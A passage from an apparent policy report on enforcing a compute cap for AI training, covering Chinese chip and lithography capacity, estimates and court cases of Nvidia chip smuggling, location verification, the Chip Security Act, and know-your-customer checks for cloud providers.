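Huawei's entire production for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, it would reach about 11 percent. In September 2026, Huawei admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Huawei had also planned to link 15,488 of its next chips, the Ascend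 960, in a single system, but the version it announced links only 4,096. Experts in the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (SETN, 2026) attribute the reduction to shortages of HBM and production capacity.

The comparison with Nvidia matters for a race between the two countries, but an enforcer has to look at the absolute number of chips, which is much less reassuring. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once in 100 days, or about 3,000 runs of 10²⁴. In practice they would complete fewer, because half of the chips are poor at training and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. But even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, each about half as fast as an H100, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months at 40 percent utilisation, so one year of purely Chinese production is enough to exceed any of the caps.

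Foreign suppliers therefore can't keep the Chinese state below a compute threshold, but they can limit how many large runs it does and how far it exceeds the threshold. To prevent violations altogether, an agreement also needs inspectors in SMIC's and CXMT's plants, which requires China's consent. A private company, or a country without its own fabs, could only use existing chips or exports from China.

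### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC still depends on foreign DUV machines, so stopping their servicing could also reduce its output. China is preparing for that. Potkin reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has started making immersion DUV machines, the type used for advanced chips, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with 130 from ASML. The Chinese machines need more testing, and JP Morgan's analysts point out that mass production depends on accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers, which making a handful of machines does not prove.

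China is further from making its own EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which is based on the Reuters report, describes a six-year program involving thousands of engineers, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes. Former ASML engineers worked on the machine under false names and used parts from older ASML models, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but TrendForce (2025) cites the view that 2030 is more realistic.

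The news since then has been less impressive. In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines use hundreds of watts. The company hopes to sell its product in three to five years, but a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, which China has struggled to copy. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years.

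These forecasts are hard to reconcile, partly because making a first working chip is a different goal from mass-producing chips economically. A government seeking chips for a secret or military project may accept costs that would bankrupt a company. An enforcer could probably rely on the EUV chokepoint until about 2030, but planning a slowdown of several decades around it would be reckless.

### Whether export controls backfire

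Critics argue that export controls speed up China's move toward self-sufficiency in chips, which would make the controls useless. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, they buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better ones. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, says the controls have helped Huawei emerge as a prominent supplier. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, while Nvidia's chief executive has said his company's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero. The DUV program also fits the argument, because it would protect Chinese fabs if foreign governments cut off sales or servicing.

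But China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022. The city of Hefei helped found CXMT in 2016, paid for about 80 percent of the first phase, and supported the company through almost a decade of losses. Beijing now also encourages companies to buy Chinese chips, so the controls are only one reason for Nvidia's decline in China.

Defenders of the controls can also cite the limits on China's chip hardware. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT's HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The Decoder presented this as a sign that the sanctions were working. Epoch AI later gave a similar figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, but for a different chip model. Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up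 from almost seven times in 2026.

Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, so it is unclear how much they sped up its program. The evidence suggests that the effects come at different times. The controls have restricted China's supply of good AI chips for several years, and the extra investment may produce results in the 2030s. That makes the controls worthwhile for a slowdown of a few years but doubtful for one of several decades. Chinese announcements also warrant some caution. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University whom Jo interviewed, thinks Beijing may publicise its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

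If China joined the slowdown and American and Chinese plants were under the same limit, new Chinese capacity would bring less of an advantage. China would still want that capacity in case the agreement collapsed, and the United States would have to decide whether to allow China to build it.

### Secret fabs

If governments controlled every known plant, a violator might try to build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible today for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

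CXMT gives an idea of what a violator would have to conceal. In almost ten years it accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (more than $5 billion). Two packaging and testing companies operate beside its plant in Hefei, and an on-site gas plant supplies most of the gas it needs. It also hired engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. CXMT makes only memory, so a secret supply chain would also need a processor fab.

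The Shenzhen prototype is the best counterexample. China kept a program with thousands of engineers out of the news for about six years, although foreign intelligence services may have known about it. But the program had produced one machine and no working chips. A production plant would need many machines, constant deliveries of chemicals and a large, steady supply of electricity.

A low compute threshold makes a violator's task easier, because the violator needs fewer chips and can use older designs. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs would eventually become feasible for this reason, but they say such a fab would still be easier to find than the small data center that used its chips.

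A known fab that secretly makes extra chips is a more immediate danger. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 580 chips of the Ascend 950 class, each with two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 such dies, so if 40 percent of them work, the run would need about twenty wafers. SMIC may process 60,000 wafers a month, and an inspector could easily miss twenty, especially if the fab overstated its number of defective dies. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a thousand times as many wafers, about a third of a month's output, which would be very hard to hide from anyone inside the plant. In either case the violator would also need HBM and packaging, so inspectors at the plants that supply them would have another chance to notice.

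Scher and colleagues would halt production at any fab that the treaty body could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend tracking the machines that make chips, which would help expose both secret fabs and unreported production lines. This tracking should probably cover used machines and major spare parts, because the builders of the Shenzhen prototype obtained parts of older ASML machines on the second-hand market.

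## Track chips from the factory to the data center

Counting chips at the packaging plant tells an enforcer how many exist. To keep them out of hidden projects, the enforcer also has to know where each one goes, through every sale and move, until someone scraps it. A complete tracking system would have five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives every chip a serial number, ideally backed by a secret key inside the chip, and enters it in a registry with the name of the first buyer.
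2. Owners declare the chips they already have, and inspectors compare these declarations with the manufacturers' sales records.
3. Anyone who wants to sell, lend or move a registered chip applies for a licence first.
4. Before granting the licence, the enforcer checks the end user. It asks who will operate the chips, who owns and finances that company, and whether the company has a building with enough power for them.
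5. Afterwards, inspectors or remote signals confirm that the chip is still where the registry places it (location verification).

Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose versions of this system, but no government runs all of it. The closest real test is the US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls include licences and end-user checks, but no complete registry and no general duty to verify where chips are. Dorsey (2026) complains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that "we have no idea where they go". Chip smuggling into China is therefore the best evidence of how a partial tracking system fails.

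### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end, most of China's AI hardware would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely.

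Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of diversion (moving legally sold chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them). These allegations, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations, total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered diversion. It assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

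At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by their yearly sales. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and the model mostly uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

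The two results are close but not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear at both ends. Epoch AI also combined them by averaging random draws from each, which makes the combined range narrower than either original range. The weakest input is the detection rate. If investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling instead of 10 percent, the true total at the export end would be eight times smaller, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

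Earlier estimates were lower. In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, thought that little smuggling was going on but expected it to grow. Grunewald and Fist later estimated for CNAS that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converts all three estimates into H100-equivalents (90 percent ranges in parentheses):

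| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | — | — |
| ChinaTalk | — | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

According to Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips grew by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each of which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. A registry therefore has to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips.

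Tighter rules probably contributed to the growth. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the following three months. A slowdown agreement would create a similar incentive, since restricting registered chips would make unregistered ones more valuable.

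### A buyer with nowhere to put the servers

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026 over about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

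Prosecutors allege that the men arranged orders through a pass-through company ("Company-1" in the indictment), while a network of brokers sent most of the servers on to China. The scheme allegedly deceived both the manufacturer's compliance team and US authorities (Faisal, 2026, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*). Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. If their average price and performance matched those of the full $2.5 billion worth of servers, they had the computing power of about 29,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days.

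The size of the orders gave the scheme away. Prosecutors say that Company-1 was buying more servers than it could store or use. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, which would need at least 80 megawatts at 1 kilowatt each. A company that has no site with that much power, and no contract to rent one, cannot be the real user. An official could check this without an inspection by asking for the electricity contract before approving the order.

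The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, stopped shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. A registry with licensed transfers could have alerted regulators earlier, because Company-1's recorded chip holdings would have grown with every delivery while its declared power capacity stayed the same.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive, so no court has yet ruled on the allegations against them.

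### Front companies for a real cloud provider

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other large case. Unlike Company-1, it has real data centers, in Malaysia, so a large server order would not by itself look suspicious.

In December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive who is a fugitive, to the Super Micro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges a conspiracy to send servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used companies he controlled to hide the purpose of the orders. The recipients allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to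 the Chinese military. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, calls this the government's most definitive allegation against Megaspeed so far.

Checking the buyer's name would not expose this pattern, because the order is in the front company's name. The enforcer has to find out who is paying and who owns the buyer, and count the chips after delivery. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (AI chips) by November 2025, but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 missing chips may not all be in China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none are.

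The new indictment also complicates Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026. Epoch AI counted the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed's missing chips separately because Megaspeed appeared to have different suppliers. If some of the servers went to China through Megaspeed, the estimate may count the same chips twice.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told Congress that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and of a clear ownership structure raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, according to the Reuters story *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). These were warning signs, but a seller loses money by turning away a large buyer, so an enforcer shouldn't leave end-user checks to the seller alone.

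A single inspection isn't enough either. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, so large that Nvidia required its staff to visit and confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists 2,400 chips from this broker as allegedly diverted. Someone can move servers the day after a visit, so the fifth step has to continue for as long as the chip works.

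### Subsidiaries abroad and the cost of checking

Chips can also come under Chinese control without entering China, if a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys them. The Commerce Department issued guidance on sales to such subsidiaries in May 2026. Tracking by location misses these sales, because a chip in a Malaysian data center passes every location check no matter who owns the data center. A rule based on ownership covers them, but the enforcer then has to trace shareholders through several countries, and the Megaspeed case suggests that a company can easily obscure who they are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the department's November 2026 rule on remote renting, which also depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

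A worldwide slowdown would make a chip owner's nationality less important. If China joined, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could own chips on the same terms as anyone else, provided it kept them at a declared site. Nationality would still matter for companies from states that refused to join the agreement.

All these checks require staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained and says this has made it almost impossible for the bureau to suppress smuggling. Meanwhile, smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so $2.5 billion of servers could bring in $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion above their cost. The defendants in New York face up to 30 years in prison, but long sentences deter less when two of the accused are out of reach.

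A slowdown agreement could raise the money through a levy on the industry it regulates. At the current rate of spending on AI chips and data centers, a 0.1 percent levy would raise about $1 billion a year.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Remote location checks would reduce the number of visits. The usual proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, or "ping". A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the total time. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and nothing can carry the answer much faster over long distances by ordinary networks. This gives an upper limit:

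maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer unless the key has leaked.

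Checking a chip's location by its response time works well when the forbidden country is far from the permitted site. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometers from the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a nearby server in little more than one millisecond to prove it is not in China. The enforcer therefore needs many servers close to data centers. Using several servers can also narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

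Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the best achievable accuracy for locating a chip at about 20 miles (32 kilometers). A signal travels that distance and back in about 0.3 milliseconds, so even a small unexplained delay matters. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to tell a declared data center from a hidden one in the same city.

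A ping also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it. If an owner extracts the key, a small device near the server can reply in place of a chip that is far away. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, so the rule has to make a missing reply grounds for inspection. The enforcer also has to allow for failures. Even if only one chip in a thousand were out of service at a given moment, a stock of 10 million would produce 10,000 false alarms.

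Developers have built working versions, and Dorsey refers to demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced stricter export compliance measures, including a requirement that "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out their computing power, use the tool. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the tool estimates location from signal delays and data that the servers report about themselves, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

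This is a useful but small start. If each of those GPUs had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, they would total 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.4 percent of the 60 million that companies are likely to own by the end of 2026. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks a legal duty by requiring exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The options, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), are facility inspections, company statements, or pings when a chip comes online.

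The options differ greatly in strength. Company-1 would presumably have signed any statement it needed to. An inspection could have exposed it, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, recommends adding random inspections like those used by nuclear inspectors. Pings are the hardest to fool, but the Commerce Department could choose a weaker option.

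The March version gives the department one year after the law takes effect to require these mechanisms, twice as long as the original bill of May 2025. The department would also have a year to write a rule for reporting tampering and chips that fail a check. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, if it decided to, so those could take about four years. The bill would also let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because a later treaty could use it. This record may be the most useful part of the bill for a slowdown, because inspectors could compare it with owners' declarations.

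The bill is narrower than the systems slowdown proposals envisage. It covers only exports, so chips that stay in the United States would remain untracked. The draft also leaves out consumer hardware and doesn't require a remote off switch, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a valid licence, and he now intends to introduce a similar measure in 2027.

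Congress is likely to decide on the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving to add the Act to the bill, along with two other chip bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it on December 3. The Act was not yet law then.

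The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that when he privately discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

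Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, since he is promoting the bill. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company now requires some of its customers to use them. The claim that tracking is infeasible is therefore hard to defend. It is fairer to call the method untested, because the demonstrations don't show that it withstands attempts to defeat it by an owner with money and engineers. The campaign group replies that trade associations are demanding tests at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide them.

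Under the American plans, data about chip locations would go to an American company or agency, and China would be unlikely to accept that for chips on its own territory. A treaty would therefore need a joint body to run the servers and hold the records, and both sides would have to trust the keys inside the chips.

### What the leak means for a cap on training

Suppose someone pooled the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation:

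660,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about twice the highest training cap in the four slowdown designs. Even the low estimate, 290,000, would just reach it. The next table compares the caps with the median estimate and with the twelve diversion cases that Epoch AI lists individually.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Share of the median estimate | Alleged cases with enough chips |
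|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.04% | 9 of 12 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.4% | 5 of 12 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 4% | 2 of 12 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 44% | None |

Pooling so many chips would be hard. Dealers sold many of them in small batches to companies that use them for their own business. The chips also come from different generations, with different speeds and memory sizes, and a training run that mixes them tends to run at the speed of the slowest. A single site would need several hundred megawatts of power and a lot of fast networking equipment, which would attract attention. A private violator could hardly manage this, but the Chinese government could probably gather a large share of the chips, because owners inside China are not breaking Chinese law and have little reason to hide their chips from the government.

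One ordinary order of smuggled chips could be enough for a violator who wants only 10²⁴ FLOP. A dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Smuggling that would be tolerable under a high compute cap can therefore undermine a low one.

Fewer chips would probably be smuggled under a slowdown agreement than under the export controls. The controls are meant to keep chips out of one country, but companies can trade them freely almost everywhere else, so a smuggler can buy them in any country with weak checks. Under a system that tracks every chip, a missing chip is a violation wherever it is, and its last registered owner has to explain the loss. China would also have to ban the open resale market that its laws now allow. Most buyers would have no reason to smuggle, because companies that want chips for ordinary business could buy them legally and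 keep them in a declared data center.

But the remaining smugglers would be more determined, some might work for a government, and the system would have to cover far more chips. Epoch AI's median estimate suggests that 3 percent of the smaller 2025 stock escaped. If the same share of a stock of 60 million escaped, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be missing. Even if better tracking cut that loss by 90 percent, 180,000 would be missing, enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. To keep the number missing below 290, the system could lose no more than one chip in 200,000. Smaller losses would do less harm if they were scattered among many owners, but no enforcer could be sure that they stayed scattered, so a low cap also requires a search for chips with no known owner.

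## Make cloud providers check their customers

A violator who can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud provider. Chip tracking doesn't detect this, because every chip used in a forbidden training run could be at its registered location.

Rented computing is also easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, while a government has little control over a chip once it has left the country. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) builds on this difference. It proposes that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks already do, to establish who a customer is and who is behind it. It argues against simply banning Chinese customers from American clouds, because they would switch to other countries' providers or to Chinese hardware,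 where American officials could not see what they were doing.

Heim and other colleagues followed in 2024 with *Governing Through the Cloud*, which looks more closely at what providers can measure and draws on six interviews with them. Most later ideas about cloud checks resemble those in these two papers.

### From the first order to a refusal

If a company asks for 1,000 H100s under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider first establishes the company's identity from its registration papers, tax number, address and list of directors. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who really control the company. The American definition covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent or exercises substantial control. The provider checks the answers against government registers and sanctions lists. It also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will rent it out to others.

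A cloud provider would report a customer to the government if, for example, the customer's funding came from an unclear source, its directors worked with research institutions in a country of concern, or it requested far more computing power than today's leading models need.

Checks this thorough would be too expensive to run on every customer, so they would apply only to those whose compute use reaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of projects were that large. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's usage into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. The scheme would set off warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and the provider would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check.

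The warnings leave little time if the cluster is large. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach the second warning after 23 days and the threshold about six days later. With 10,000 H100s, the threshold comes only 14 hours after the second warning. For a large order, the provider therefore has to finish the check before it switches on the chips. Egan and Heim expect this to be practical, because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team first.

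*Governing Through the Cloud* adds a stricter option, in which the provider withholds the chips until the customer proves that a regulator has approved the training run. If the provider later finds a violation, it can stop the job, reduce the number of chips or close the account. The paper keeps detection and punishment separate, since a regulator may want to suspend a customer based on intelligence that the provider doesn't have. To protect privacy, providers could report only customers they have reasonable grounds to suspect.

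A low cap on training would make the scheme much more burdensome than its designers intended. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which many ordinary companies can spend on computing. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, which becomes less likely as the threshold falls.

### What a provider can see

Providers already collect much of the information they would need, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines running. This table follows the categories in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

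| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer can have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
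| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, more precisely | Partly, probably by making the job slower |
| Code and training data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Providers normally can't inspect it |

Billing records are the most useful item because they are hard to fake. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can't perform more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider can rule out most customers this way without knowing what they are working on.

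For the remaining customers, total computation isn't enough to identify a forbidden run, because it may include many small experiments or inference for a chatbot. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the computation of the final training run, so a customer's total can exceed a limit even if none of its runs is forbidden.

The pattern of activity can help a cloud provider work out what a customer is running. In a typical large training run of 2024, tens of thousands of chips worked at a nearly constant rate, exchanged data with one another in regular patterns and sent little to the internet. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

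*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that this result may not hold in a commercial data center, because researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. With even a 5 percent error rate, a provider that tested 2,000 legal jobs could wrongly accuse 100 customers. The paper therefore proposes that customers declare what they are doing, and that providers use the software to decide which declarations to check more closely. Reinforcement learning probably makes the software's task harder, since it mixes training with a lot of inference.

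A provider also can't tell whether a customer is training a new model or improving a public one unless it reads the code or data. The difference matters under the MIRI draft, which allows a tenth as much computation for improvements as for new models. Hardware that proves such facts without revealing the rest of the customer's work is still immature, and it belongs with the inspection of data centers.

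### Splitting the job and hiding the customer

The simplest way around a threshold is to split a training run so that it stays below the threshold at each provider. A customer could do the first third of the run with one provider, copy the unfinished model to a second and complete it at a third. This needs no fast connection between the sites, because only one is working at a time. If the whole run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, each provider handles a third of that, which is too little to trigger the first warning.

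*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that cloud providers monitor each customer's rate of computation as well as the total. The rate shows whether a customer has a cluster big enough for a forbidden training run, even if the customer leaves before finishing one. This works well under a high cap, but to catch a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a provider would have to flag every customer with about 290 H100s, and most of them would be doing something legal.

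Providers could also compare their customer lists. Cryptographic methods let two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows. The providers would need to compare beneficial owners as well as company names, because a customer can use a different shell company for each account, as chip smugglers do.

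If a provider rents 5,000 chips to a smaller cloud company that rents them out to others, the provider sees one large customer with a plausible business. Only the reseller knows who uses the chips, so the duty to check customers has to apply to each reseller too.

Finally, a customer can avoid the rule by using a provider in a country that doesn't have it. A government that controls the supply of chips can still pressure that provider by threatening to block further sales. This works on companies that want to grow or replace old hardware, but it has much less effect on a provider that is content with the chips it has, and none on one that uses Chinese chips.

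### American law and Chinese customers

The United States has developed its cloud rules mainly to stop hackers and keep computing power from China. To counter cyberattacks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in 2021 to make cloud providers verify account holders' identities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

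In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers and report very large training runs. American customers were exempt. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the government could have made a provider block foreign customers only for a pattern of malicious hacking, so a dangerous training run would not have been enough. Biden's order is no longer in force.

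The next attempt was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights. It relied partly on buyers' promises. According to JD Supra, the final recipient in certain sales had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside 18 approved places, and renting out access counted as a transfer. The rule also gave providers a reason to ask what customers would do with a finished model. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could be liable for helping a customer export a controlled model illegally.

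The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. But it kept many of the rule's customer checks as conditions in individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). When it began considering sales of some older AI chips to China in January 2026, it also required buyers to screen remote users. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the license conditions, which put restrictions on renting to companies from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

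Congress has worked on the same gap. Export law mainly covers goods that move, but a rented chip stays where it is. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would explicitly extend the law to foreigners who use controlled chips over the internet. In June, two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That would help providers who fear legal trouble for reporting, but a provider could still choose not to report a profitable customer.

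Chinese companies have meanwhile rented chips that they couldn't buy. The Commerce Department's latest rule targets Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centers, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement doesn't include the number of chips, and rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones because no servers go missing.

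### The November 2026 rule

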